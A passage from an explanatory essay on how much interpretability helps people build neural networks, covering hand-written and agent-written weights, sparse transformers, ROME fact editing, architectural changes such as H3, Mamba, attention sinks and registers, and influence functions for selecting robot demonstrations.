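Chris Olah, one of the researchers, then wrote a small Python program that set the weights of a new network without using the original ones. It set about 50,000 weights, for hundreds of neurons in five layers. The hand-written detectors responded to artificial curves much as the trained ones did, across a range of orientations and radii. They worked less well with colours and textures.

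In this case, someone did read an encoding and build from it. As engineering, though, a long study of ten neurons produced a slightly worse copy of a part that the trained network already had. The copy lacked the sort of detail that Lillicrap and Kording would expect a compact description to leave out.

### Agents that write weights

In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to write a transformer's weights in code, without any training. An agent revised its code 30 to 50 times, testing each version's accuracy on 200 examples. A separate model checked afterwards for violations. The researchers also reran the code on altered data to confirm that the weights hadn't come from the examples.

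The agents worked on 13 tasks with known algorithms, such as sorting and multiplication. With Claude Opus 5.5, all 26 runs reached 100 percent accuracy on 2,000 new examples. For the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the agent used an ancient method that repeatedly replaces a pair $(A, B)$ with $(|A-B|, \min(A,B))$. Starting from 18 and 12, this gives

$$(18,12) \to (6,12) \to (6,6) \to (0,6) \to (6,0),$$

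and the answer is 6. Three hidden units carry out one replacement, and the network repeats them 1,000 times. That is exactly enough for 999 and 1, a slow case among the three-digit inputs in the test.

Once a network was accurate, the agents made it smaller. The smallest accurate networks had a median of 166 weights with Opus, 41,600 with the weaker Sonnet 5.5 and 100,000 with Haiku 5.5. An agent in *Infinity Machine* (2026) took on a public challenge to find the smallest transformer that adds ten-digit numbers. It designed one with five parameters in eight minutes for $1.05, and the network got all 10,010 test sums right.

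The agents did much worse on language tasks. On three of four, including judging whether a film review is positive, their networks clearly beat always giving the most common answer. On the fourth, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, they did worse than that. The best review classifier contained 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a rule that reverses praise after a word like "not". The language networks stayed near 190,000 weights because the agents had no algorithm to compress them into.

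Mehta and colleagues also tested whether the networks could be described briefly. Opus described each one in at most 200 words, and a fresh session rebuilt it from the description alone. The rebuilt networks scored 100 percent on every algorithmic task and lost about 1.4 percentage points on the language tasks. The description conveyed the method, but it could not list 1,515 patterns in 200 words, so the second session must have supplied many of the words from its own knowledge of English.

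The same approach did better at predicting how the brain's visual areas respond to pictures. An agent wrote 14 kinds of image computation, and a fitted regression turned their outputs into predictions. In higher visual areas, the predictions had a correlation of 0.317 with the recorded activity, against 0.256 for the best of seven classical hand-designed models. Most of the improvement during the search came in the first nine rounds, when the agents rediscovered filters that neuroscientists had described long before. In each of these cases, how well the hand-written network performed depended on how well people already understood the task.

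### Networks trained to be easier to read

Most trained networks are much harder to read than the curve detectors, because each weight takes part in many computations. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers in which this is less of a problem, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, their program set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

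Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest set of parts (a circuit) that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones they found in an ordinary transformer with the same prediction error.

One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes, such as single neurons, and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the place where the closing mark belongs.

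Another circuit detects whether a list in the code is nested inside a second list, and so needs two closing brackets. It averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the text so far. This is the same calculation as in the compiled program above, with an opening bracket in place of the x, but here gradient descent found it unaided. Averaging should make the circuit mistake long nested lists for flat ones. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, but two among 40 tokens give only 0.05. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

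By understanding the circuit, the researchers could predict where the model would fail, and a builder could use that to choose better training examples. However, with the total number of weights fixed, sparser models predicted text less well. Gao and colleagues describe sparse models as "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. Larger models improve both prediction and readability, but nobody had yet kept them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Each of the three fully explained circuits took one person about a day of work. Even then, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that a weight with a clear role in one circuit may do something different in another.

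### Changing one fact

Editing a network takes less knowledge than writing one, because training has already set nearly all the weights. The best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes a single fact in a language model. Meng and colleagues introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022).

ROME treats part of a feed-forward layer as a memory that stores values under keys, a common view of these layers that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. The key is the list of numbers that enters the layer's second weight matrix when the model reads the subject of the fact, and the value is the list that comes out. The method has three steps:

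1. Find the layer. Meng and colleagues disrupted the model's reading of the subject and then restored its internal activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought back the right answer. They call this causal tracing, and it pointed to feed-forward layers in the early and middle part of the network.
2. Find the new value. A program runs gradient descent to get a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, say England instead of France.
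3. Change the matrix $W$ so that the key $k_*$ now produces that value.

The change is the product of a column $u$ and a row $r^\top$, written out in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025):

$$W' = W + u\,r^\top, \qquad W'k_* \approx v_* .$$

The model with two weights can serve as a tiny memory of this kind. With weights (2,1), it stores the value 2 under the key (1,0) and 3 under the key (1,1). To change the first value to 5, we can add 3 to the first weight. The weights become (5,1), but this unintentionally raises the value under (1,1) to 6. To keep that value at 3, we can add (3,−3) to the original weights instead. The weights are then (5,−2), and the two keys give 5 and 3, but the key (0,1), which used to give 1, now gives −2. Any change to shared weights affects every key that overlaps with it, and an editor can protect only the keys that someone thinks to check. *Representation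 Shattering in Transformers* (2024) explains that, as a precaution, ROME's search for $v_*$ includes sample inputs whose answers should stay the same.

An edit can also change too little. Meng and colleagues found that the model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so an editor has to change both. Even after a successful edit, the model still makes up plausible facts that are likely to be false. Meng and colleagues offer ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to train models.

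People can use ROME to change a fact without first locating it. *CounterMoral* (2026) applied it to moral judgments at a software toolkit's default layer, without tracing where those judgments were stored. The location may still matter, since someone had to choose the default. The method also needs surprisingly little understanding of how the fact is encoded. Gradient descent has to find the numbers that make up the value for England, because nobody knows what they should be. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) used the same procedure on Mamba, a state-space model, which suggests that the method depends more on general properties of weight matrices than on a detailed reading of any one network.

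### What a complete reading would contain

The usefulness of a complete and correct account of a large language model would depend partly on its length. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argued that the core of such an account would be short in a 2023 debate with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, published as *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*.

Bushnaq starts from the fact that networks answer correctly on inputs that were not in their training data. A polynomial with 175 billion coefficients, as many as GPT-3 has weights, could fit the same text but would fail on anything new, because it would in effect be a lookup table. In his view, a fit that also works on new data must be simple in some sense, so the network must be running an algorithm with a much shorter description than its weights. He also assumes, in what he calls a leap of faith, that this description will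 look like a program whose parts people can understand one at a time.

He supports the argument with singular learning theory, which counts how many directions the weights can move in without worsening the fit. Each such direction makes the network simpler by about one weight. For example, the third weight in the small model is unconstrained, so that model is no more complex than one with two weights.

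This is a good reason to think that trained networks are simpler than their size suggests, but it doesn't show how much simpler. The bound from Goldblum and colleagues guarantees that functions with short descriptions generalize, but not the converse. Bushnaq also assumes a network with more weights than training examples, whereas language models now train on many tokens per weight. Chinchilla, for example, trained on 20. At 16 bits each, its 70 billion weights come to 1.12 trillion bits. If we count every token as an independent example, which is too generous, the square root in the bound is about 0.53 even if the weights can't be compressed. A model trained on that much text could therefore generalize to some extent without containing a short algorithm.

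Segerie called the argument one of the best he had heard that interpretability is feasible, but replied that a short description may still be impossible for any human to understand. He pointed to a study of how GPT-2 decides whether a sentence should continue with "John" or "Mary". The circuit that researchers found for this one choice was already huge, and it didn't explain all of the model's performance. A commenter on the debate similarly argued that even if a trillion weights amounted to only 100 million effective ones, that would still be far too many for anyone to comprehend.

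Both debaters accept that models memorize some things. Bushnaq's example is the name of Tom Cruise's mother, which no algorithm can derive. He thinks memorization is easy to understand because it is just a database, and that the hard part is understanding what determines when the model looks something up.

The database may be very large, though. At Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 bits of knowledge per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can hold

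$$8\times10^9 \times 2 \text{ bits} = 16\times10^9 \text{ bits} = 2 \text{ gigabytes}.$$

As plain text, that would fill about a million pages of 2,000 characters. The commenter also mentions a conjecture that the core algorithm of a general intelligence would take about 100,000 bytes. Nobody has measured this, but if it were right, the facts would take 20,000 times as much space as the algorithm. Bushnaq could then be right about the algorithm even if Lillicrap and Kording are also right that no compact description captures everything the network knows.

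### What a builder could do with it

For copying a model, a complete reading adds nothing, since duplicating the file is enough.

Fully understanding a model's weights would help compress them, but only up to a point, because the model still needs space to store facts. Eight billion weights take 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Rounding them to 8 bits halves the file without requiring any understanding of the weights, and in Allen-Zhu and Li's tests it lost no knowledge. If the model stores as many facts as it can hold, fully understanding its weights could shrink the 8-gigabyte version to 2 gigabytes at best, unless the builder is willing to discard some facts. A model that holds fewer facts could be compressed further.

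A reading of the weights would probably help most with repair. An editor could find every place where the model stores or uses a fact, instead of changing one direction and missing the other. Someone who understood the bracket circuit could replace its average with a count, so that it no longer failed on long lists. In one small precedent, cited by Lindner and colleagues, researchers replaced some components of a transformer trained on modular addition with their own idealized versions, and its performance improved. Segerie, however, compares the situation to a bug in a large code base that a new programmer doesn't fully understand, where he thinks rewriting a module is often easier than patching it.

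Moving a part from one model to another would require reading both, because the second model may encode the same information differently, as Blank and colleagues' OLMo and Qwen models seem to. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues connected a sparse model to an ordinary one with small networks that translate between their activations. They trained these networks together with the sparse model instead of working out the translation by hand. With a complete reading, an engineer might write the translation directly, but training one, or distilling the ability, may well take less work.

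Writing a new model by hand is the hardest case, because a builder who had the algorithm would still need to fill the database of facts. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, a fact takes about 8 bits on average, so 2 gigabytes would hold about two billion facts. At one ROME edit per second, entering them would take over 60 years. Methods that edit many facts at once would be faster, and a builder who fully understood the storage format might load a whole table directly. But someone would first have to turn a vast amount of text into that table, which is a large part of what training does now.

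The algorithm could be more valuable than its length suggests, because nobody has it. Bushnaq says that people will know they have understood a language model when they can write one in Python without training. Segerie agrees that this would be powerful but considers it dangerous, since engineers could then optimize each module and AI might advance much faster. Bushnaq concedes that some of the knowledge would have this effect. Although they disagree about whether interpretability is worthwhile, both expect that fully understanding a model would substantially help people build AI. However, they are predicting the effects of something nobody has done, and the understanding would come from a model that had already been trained.

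Segerie and Bushnaq also disagree about whether people need to read a trained network to get the algorithm. Segerie would rather have language models help write the program from scratch. Bushnaq replied that people had tried to write such programs for decades without much success, and that the language models of 2023 could do little that human programmers couldn't. Mehta and colleagues' results fit his reply so far. Three years later, much stronger agents could write exact networks for problems with known algorithms, but for language they still resorted to word lists and crude rules.

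## Architectures improved by looking inside a network

Improving a network can take much less knowledge than writing one by hand, because a builder can find a fault worth fixing in one layer without knowing what every part should do. Several times, researchers have looked inside trained networks, found a fault or a useful mechanism, and changed the architecture. These cases are the main evidence against the claim that builders gain little from studying what training produces.

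Architectures improved by looking inside a network can count against the view that a network's knowledge comes from its training data and optimization. How much they do depends on whether the researchers found part of the network's stored knowledge or a general way of computing. It also depends on whether testing the network's answers, or plain trial and error, would have led to the same change.

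### The first layers of AlexNet

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for 16.4 percent of images, compared with about 26 percent for the runner-up. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) complained that nobody knew why such networks worked, so they could be improved only by trial and error. They built a tool that shows which pattern in a picture activates a given unit.

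A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image and records how strongly each filter responds at each place. A pooling step then keeps only the largest response in each small area. Zeiler and Fergus's tool runs this process backwards:

1. Show the network a picture, keep one activation in the layer of interest, and set the others to zero.
2. Undo the pooling by putting each value back where the largest response was. The program recorded these places on the way up.
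3. Set negative values to zero, as the network itself does.
4. Apply the same filters in flipped form, which gives a pattern in the layer below. Repeat until the pattern consists of pixels.

The filters in AlexNet's first layer responded to very fine or very coarse patterns, with little in between. The pictures from the second layer contained aliasing, the false patterns that arise when a program samples an image too sparsely. AlexNet moved its first filters four pixels at a time, a distance called the stride. With a stride of 4, stripes that repeat every 5 pixels can produce the same samples as stripes that repeat every 20, but with a stride of 2 their samples differ.

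Zeiler and Fergus reduced AlexNet's stride from 4 to 2 and its filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7. Their copy of AlexNet had an error of 18.1 percent on validation images, and the new network had 16.5 percent. By averaging six networks, they reached 14.8 percent on the test images, the best published result on that dataset at the time.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the two changes, because Zeiler and Fergus also restored the many connections in layers 3 to 5 that AlexNet's designers had left out when they split the network across two graphics chips. The first layer also does about 1.6 times as much arithmetic, since the smaller stride gives four times as many filter positions, each with 49 pixels to process instead of 121. Zeiler and Fergus lowered the error by another half point, to 16.0 percent, just by making layers 3 to 5 wider.

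The flaw was in how AlexNet sampled pictures of any kind, not in what it had learned about dogs or keyboards. Accuracy tests could have shown that a smaller stride works better, if someone had thought to try one. But training took about 12 days on one chip, so trying every combination of four filter sizes and three strides would have taken about 144 days. The visualization probably saved much of that time.

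*A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) credits the new design to the visualizations and contrasts it with earlier trial and error. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) warns that interpreting such pictures is subjective, because the people who invented the visualization method usually do it by eye. In this case, the lower error provided an independent check. Later designers followed the general lesson more closely than the exact numbers. ResNet-50 also begins with 7-by-7 filters and a stride of 2, but other successful networks used even smaller filters and strides.

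### How a transformer continues a repeated pattern

The induction head is the best-known mechanism found inside a language model. If the text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and then "The cat" again, an induction head makes "sat" more likely as the next word. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that such heads play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without changing its weights.

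An attention head computes three lists of numbers for each token, called the query, the key and the value. It scores each earlier token by the dot product of the current token's query and that token's key. As in the compiled networks, it converts the scores into shares and outputs the average of the values, weighted by these shares.

The mechanism needs two heads in successive layers. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) sketches how the heads can solve a small recall task. Given the sequence a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a, the model should answer 2, because 2 came after the first a.

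1. In the first head, each token's query encodes the position just before it, and each token's key encodes its own position. Every token therefore attends to its predecessor and copies its identity. The token 2 now carries the information that it came after an a.
2. In the second head, the query is the current token's identity, and each key is the identity of the token's predecessor. The query of the final a matches only the key of the 2.
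3. The value is the identity of the token itself, so the head's output is 2.

If the match scores 10 and the other eight tokens score 0, the 2 gets a share of $e^{10}/(e^{10}+8)$, or 99.96 percent.

These steps work for any tokens, including a name the model has never seen, so an induction head is a general computation and stores no facts. It is also unusually simple. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how one forms in a simplified transformer in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They proved that training moves the weights within only 19 dimensions, and found that three of these account for the head's appearance. The time the head takes to appear grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length makes it take about four times as long.

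Researchers can test whether a model depends on induction heads by switching them off. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) did this in models that had to learn patterns in artificial token sequences. Without induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, while a model with 3 billion weights did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little or no effect. This is strong evidence that the models depend on induction heads for tasks of this kind. Induction heads are a less complete explanation of in-context learning in general, partly because, as *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) notes, the explanation covers attention heads but not feed-forward layers.

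### A layer designed for recall

Attention is expensive with long texts because each new token has to be compared with all earlier ones. A state-space model avoids this by carrying a summary of fixed size, called the state, from one token to the next:

$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i, \qquad y_i = C x_i + D u_i .$$

Here $u_i$ is the input at token $i$, $x_i$ is the state, $y_i$ is the output, and training finds the matrices $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$. In 2022, these models predicted text much less well than transformers. To find out why, Fu and colleagues tested small two-layer models on two recall tasks inspired by the work on induction heads. In one, the model must recall which token followed a special marker. The other is associative recall, the letter-and-number task above. The table gives accuracies in percent.

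| Model | Token after a marker | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

S4D and Gated State Spaces were existing state-space models. Fu and colleagues concluded that they lacked two abilities: remembering a token that comes after a particular event, and comparing tokens in different places. They designed a new layer, H3, to supply both:

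$$\text{output} = Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big).$$

The signals $Q$, $K$ and $V$ play the roles of query, key and value, and $\odot$ multiplies two signals number by number. The first state-space model can delay its input by one token, and the second can keep a running total. A simplified version of the part that looks after the key a would process the sequence a 2 c 4 a like this:

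| Signal | a | 2 | c | 4 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $K$ (1 if the token is a) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $K$ delayed by one token | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $V$ (the number, if there is one) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Delayed $K$ times $V$ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Running total | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $Q$ (1 if the token is a) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The delay replaces the first attention head, which passed each token information about what came before it. Multiplying by $Q$ replaces the second head's matching step.

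Fu and colleagues then trained language models of about 125 million weights on the same text with the same settings. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction error. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Architecture | Perplexity without attention | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
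| S4D | 24.9 | |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

An ordinary transformer scored 20.6, so H3 without attention layers closed most of the gap between state-space models and transformers. But adding two layers of ordinary attention reduced H3's lead over Gated State Spaces from 3.0 points to 0.2, presumably because the attention layers could do the recalling. Trying this mixture didn't require knowing about induction heads, and the Gated State Spaces team had already tried it.

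Fu and colleagues say that research on the mechanisms inside transformers informed H3's design and their choice of tasks. They also drew on linear attention, an approximation of attention that needs less computation, and they trace associative recall to a 2016 paper, published years before anyone described induction heads. Anyone can measure a model's 6.8 percent score on a recall task from its answers alone, but the research on induction heads gave them a reason to expect that such a tiny task would matter for real text.

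### Based, Mamba and a disputed influence

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists both H3 and a later model, Based, as improvements that came from the discovery of induction heads. Based combines exact attention over a short window of recent tokens with linear attention over the rest. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) reports that, across many architectures, a model with a larger state recalls more but needs more memory, and presents Based as the answer to this trade-off. Builders can adjust the balance by changing the sizes of the window and the linear attention's summary. At 1.3 billion weights, Based generated text with up to 24 times the throughput of a fast implementation of ordinary attention. The 2024 paper's abstract is about recall and doesn't mention induction heads, so they probably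 influenced Based indirectly, through recall tests like those for H3.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about Mamba, the most prominent state-space model. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, they write that induction heads provided a mechanism that older state-space models lacked, "directly influencing the design" of Mamba's selective state updates.

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, give a more complicated account. In older state-space models, the matrices are the same for every token, so the model can't decide to remember one token and ignore the next. Mamba computes some of them from the current token. In the simplest case, this gives

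$$g_t = \sigma(\text{linear function of } x_t), \qquad h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t,$$

where $h_t$ is the state, $x_t$ is now the input, and $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the state is 2 and the next input is 7. If $g_t$ is 0.01, the state hardly moves, to 2.05. If $g_t$ is 0.99, it becomes 6.95 and the old content is nearly gone.

Gu and Dao say they based this mechanism on intuition from two artificial tasks, induction heads and selective copying. Selective copying, which comes from a 2019 paper on another subject, requires a model to reproduce certain tokens scattered at random among irrelevant ones. They cite gates in recurrent networks, a much older type of model that also carries a state from token to token, for the mechanism's specific form. They add that earlier work tried a special case of selection in 2020. It wasn't widely adopted because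 a model whose matrices change with each token can't use the fast convolutions that made state-space models practical. A large part of Gu and Dao's contribution was a program that runs the selective version efficiently on graphics chips.

Their measurements show how much selection is worth. The language models here have about 350 million weights.

| Block design | State-space layer | Selective copying (percent) | Perplexity on text |
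|---|---|---|---|
| H3 | Fixed (S4) | 57.0 | 10.30 |
| H3 | Selective | 99.7 | 8.95 |
| Mamba | Fixed (S4) | 56.4 | 10.54 |
| Mamba | Selective | 99.8 | 8.69 |

On the induction-heads task, a small Mamba model trained on sequences of 256 tokens remained perfectly accurate on sequences of about a million tokens, while no other model remained accurate beyond twice its training length. The attention models ran out of memory above 16,384 tokens. A Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights averaged 63.3 percent on a set of language tests, compared with 61.7 percent for a transformer with 6.9 billion weights trained on the same data.

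Gu and Dao took from the research on induction heads a test and a sense of what their model should be able to do, but not the mechanism. Orgad and colleagues are therefore right that induction heads had an influence, but "directly" is too strong. The research also influenced Mamba through H3, whose block Gu and Dao simplified to make Mamba's. Mamba also seems to repeat patterns differently from a transformer. According to *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), it recognizes repeated sequences by building up its state gradually and needs longer contexts before the ability emerges.

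Someone could probably have arrived at Mamba without the research on induction heads, since the gates, the copying task and an early form of selection already existed. The research may have made the right goal obvious sooner. Mamba's layers are still used, often with attention, as in AI21's Jamba and NVIDIA's Nemotron-H models.

### Attention with nowhere to go

The shares of attention that a head assigns to tokens always add up to 1, even when no token is relevant, so an induction head that finds no earlier match still attends to something. If 99 tokens all score 0, each gets about 1 percent of the attention, and the head adds a meaningless average of their values to the model's calculations.

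Trained transformers usually avoid this by giving a high score to the first token, whatever it happens to be. Suppose it scores 10 and the other 99 tokens score 0. The first token then gets

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+99} \approx 99.6 \text{ percent}.$$

An attention sink is a token that absorbs attention a head doesn't need. If its value is close to zero, the head's output is close to zero too, and the head is effectively switched off. When a real match has a score of 15, it takes 99.3 percent of the attention, and the head works normally. The first token suits the role of sink because every later token can attend to it. The compiled networks of Lindner and colleagues use the opening marker, with its score of 50, as a sink by design. Gradient descent produced much the same solution without anyone specifying it.

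To keep memory use constant in a long conversation, a program can store keys and values for only the most recent tokens. Sinks explained why models broke down when the first token dropped out of this window. In the example, removing it takes $e^{10}$ out of the denominator, and the share of each irrelevant token jumps from 0.0045 percent to 1 percent. StreamingLLM, a method from 2023, permanently keeps the first four tokens along with the recent ones. This restored normal predictions over very long texts without retraining. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks worked nearly as well, which confirms that the original tokens' meaning was irrelevant. The method doesn't let a model remember anything from the text it has discarded.

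Later architectures make the sink unnecessary. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, give each head a learned number $b$ and calculate the shares as

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{b} + \sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of token $i$. With $b = 10$ and 99 scores of 0, the shares add up to only 0.45 percent, and the rest of the attention goes nowhere. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has gated attention, which multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. A gate near 0 switches the head off directly. The history of the gate is a mixed case, however. Alibaba's researchers compared many gate designs by their effect on the model's performance, and gates are an old idea in neural networks. The near disappearance of sinks helps explain why their best design works, but people could have picked it from the scores alone.

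StreamingLLM is better evidence for the value of inspection. Behavioural tests had shown that dropping old tokens broke the model, and the attention patterns showed which tokens mattered. Still, an engineer might have found the answer in an afternoon by trying different sets of tokens to keep, since no attempt needs training. The insight follows from the formula for attention and would hold whatever the model had learned.

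Potts counts the study of attention sinks as interpretability, but admits that such analyses may be "free-form" and mixed with intuition and experiment. Plotting where attention goes provides much less than the full account of a network's encoding that Bushnaq and Segerie argued about, which limits what the case can prove.

### Spare tokens for images

Darcet and colleagues found a related oddity in large vision transformers that had trained for long enough. A small share of the image patches had activations far larger than the rest. These patches lay mostly in plain background, such as empty sky. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations and found that the activations held less information than usual about the patch itself and more about the whole image. The network had apparently reused patches that contained little information as working space.

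The remedy was to add a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image, and to discard them after the final layer. After training with registers, the large activations no longer appeared in the patches, and maps of the model's attention became much cleaner. Classification accuracy changed little, but the gains were larger for tasks that depend on individual patches, especially finding objects without labels. Meta kept registers in DINOv3, its 2025 family of vision models.

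This is perhaps the best example of a flaw that ordinary tests would miss, since a builder who looked only at classification accuracy would have seen nothing wrong. One behavioural sign was that a method for finding objects from a model's activations worked surprisingly badly with an otherwise better model, but this didn't suggest the remedy. A builder might have added spare tokens by chance, but would have had little reason to keep them if classification was the only test. As with sinks, the finding was about where a network carries out its computation, and it applied to models with different training objectives.

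### Canon layers

In 2025, Allen-Zhu, who had studied how language models store facts about invented people, proposed a small addition to the transformer called a Canon layer. It adds to each token's activations a weighted sum of those activations and the activations of the previous three tokens. This passes information directly from one token to the next and takes little compute. In an ordinary transformer, information can move between tokens only through attention, as in the first step of an induction head.

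Allen-Zhu developed Canon layers using artificial tasks that each isolate one skill, such as following a chain of references over several steps. Adding the layers let models follow longer chains and greatly improved weaker designs, including linear attention. The reasoning behind the layers concerns how information moves inside a network, but the evidence for them is test scores from models trained with and without them. Well-designed behavioural tests were therefore enough to find this improvement.

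Trial and error had also come close to this component. H3's one-token delay is a special case of the same operation, and Mamba's blocks contain a similar short convolution. In 2021, an automated search of many transformer variations at Google arrived at short convolutions over neighbouring tokens, placed inside the attention layers, but gave no explanation of why they helped. Allen-Zhu's work offers an explanation, along with evidence that the component helps in many architectures. Builders can use both to decide where to put it.

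### Why none of the findings were facts

The findings in these cases concern sampling an image, looking up a token, switching off a head, and storing or passing on intermediate results. No builder used a fact about the world that a network had learned. A plausible reason is that a general computation can be short enough for a person to understand, and is useful in the next network whatever data that network learns from. A fact about Seattle is useful only to a network whose task requires it, and training on text that contains the fact will supply it anyway.

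The cases are therefore evidence against the broad claim that looking inside a network doesn't help people build better ones. They are much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that builders don't need to know how a network stores its knowledge. They also fit Lillicrap and Kording's view fairly well, since the researchers took compact ideas from the trained networks and didn't extract the mass of particular facts.

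### The attempts that nobody reports

Five or six successes don't show how often inspection works. If researchers had proposed ten architectural changes based on what they saw inside networks and five helped, inspection would be an excellent way to improve networks, but if they had proposed five hundred and five helped, random changes might have done as well. The published record doesn't show the success rate, because researchers seldom write papers about such changes when they don't help. Zeiler and Fergus, for instance, write that they explored different architectures but don't report how many other first-layer designs they tried.

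Potts says that "one could create a very long list" of improvements that came from interpretability, and he may be right, but such a list would leave out the attempts that failed. Orgad and colleagues, who also want the field to be useful, acknowledge that their successful examples are a small fraction of the literature and that architectures still improve largely by trial and error. Surveys can be used to estimate that fraction. People who build models by trial and error don't publish most of their failed runs either, so a fair comparison would require both they and interpretability researchers to record their attempts before they know the results.

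Published accounts may also make these successes look more orderly than they were. A paper presents an observation, then an idea, then a gain, even if the researchers had the idea first and found the observation that justified it afterwards. This doubt is weakest for H3, because Fu and colleagues name their influences and the new layer does much better than the old ones on recall tests. It is strongest for the gate in Qwen's attention, because its designers could see from the scores that it worked, and the explanation through attention sinks would be just as convincing if they had found it afterwards.

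## Using a model's internals to guide its training

The findings that improved architectures were general, but someone still training a network can also use information specific to that network, such as which examples made it worse or which direction in its activations is associated with flattery. Builders normally choose data and rewards by testing the trained network, but some researchers have also tried using its weights and activations to choose them.

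Zhang and colleagues argue that making models larger and training them with more data and computation is reaching its limits, so further progress must come from improving models "from the inside". A method that uses a model's internals supports this argument only if it works better than ordinary changes to training and uses a reasonable amount of computation.

### Tracing a result back to the examples

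A builder could measure how much one training example matters by removing it, training again and comparing the two networks. For 300 examples, that takes 300 extra training runs. An influence function estimates the same change from a single trained network:

$$I = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell .$$

Here $f$ is whatever the builder wants to measure, and $\ell$ is the error on the training example. The matrix $H$ describes how the average training error curves around the trained weights. Multiplying by its inverse turns the example's gradient into an estimate of how far the weights would move if the example counted slightly more. Removing one of $n$ examples changes $f$ by about $-I/n$. Without $H$, the formula would compare two gradients, much as the kernel $K_w$ does.

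Suppose a model has one weight $w$ and predicts $w$ for every input. With labels of 1, 2 and 6 and an error of $\frac{1}{2}(w-y)^2$ on each, training ends at the average, 3. For the influence of the label 6 on the prediction, $\nabla f = 1$, $H = 1$ and $\nabla \ell = 3 - 6 = -3$, which gives $I = 3$. The formula therefore estimates that removing this label would lower the prediction by 1, to 2. Removing it would actually lower the prediction by 1.5, to the average of 1 and 2. The estimated drop is a third too small because one label out of three is a large part of the data. With 300 labels, it would be too small by only one part in 300.

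Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, applied influence functions to robots that learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. All the demonstrations succeed, but some of them still make the robot worse. The error on the demonstrations is a poor guide to which ones, because a robot can imitate each movement closely and still fail the task. CUPID works in five steps:

1. Train the robot's network on all the demonstrations.
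2. Let the robot attempt the task, 100 times in simulation or 25 times with real hardware. Record 1 for each success and −1 for each failure.
3. For every action in these attempts, estimate how much each demonstration influenced the probability of that action.
4. Add up each demonstration's influences, multiplied by the 1 or −1 of the attempt. A demonstration that encouraged the actions in failed attempts gets a low total.
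5. Remove the demonstrations with the lowest totals and train again.

The best-known result comes from Transport, a simulated task that requires two robot arms. A variant of CUPID that also scores the quality of each demonstration selected fewer than 33 percent of the 300 demonstrations. A network trained on this selection had a higher success rate than the standard published network, although it had less than a tenth as many weights. Orgad and colleagues cite the 33 percent figure without naming the task, but the results varied by task. About 15 percent of the data was enough on the easiest of the three simulated tasks, while on the third, removing almost any demonstration made the robot perform worse.

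Agia and colleagues compared CUPID with DemInf, which selects demonstrations by quality without using the robot's attempts. People had given higher ratings to the demonstrations that DemInf selected, but the networks trained on CUPID's selection did as well or better, so the demonstrations that look best to people aren't always the most useful.

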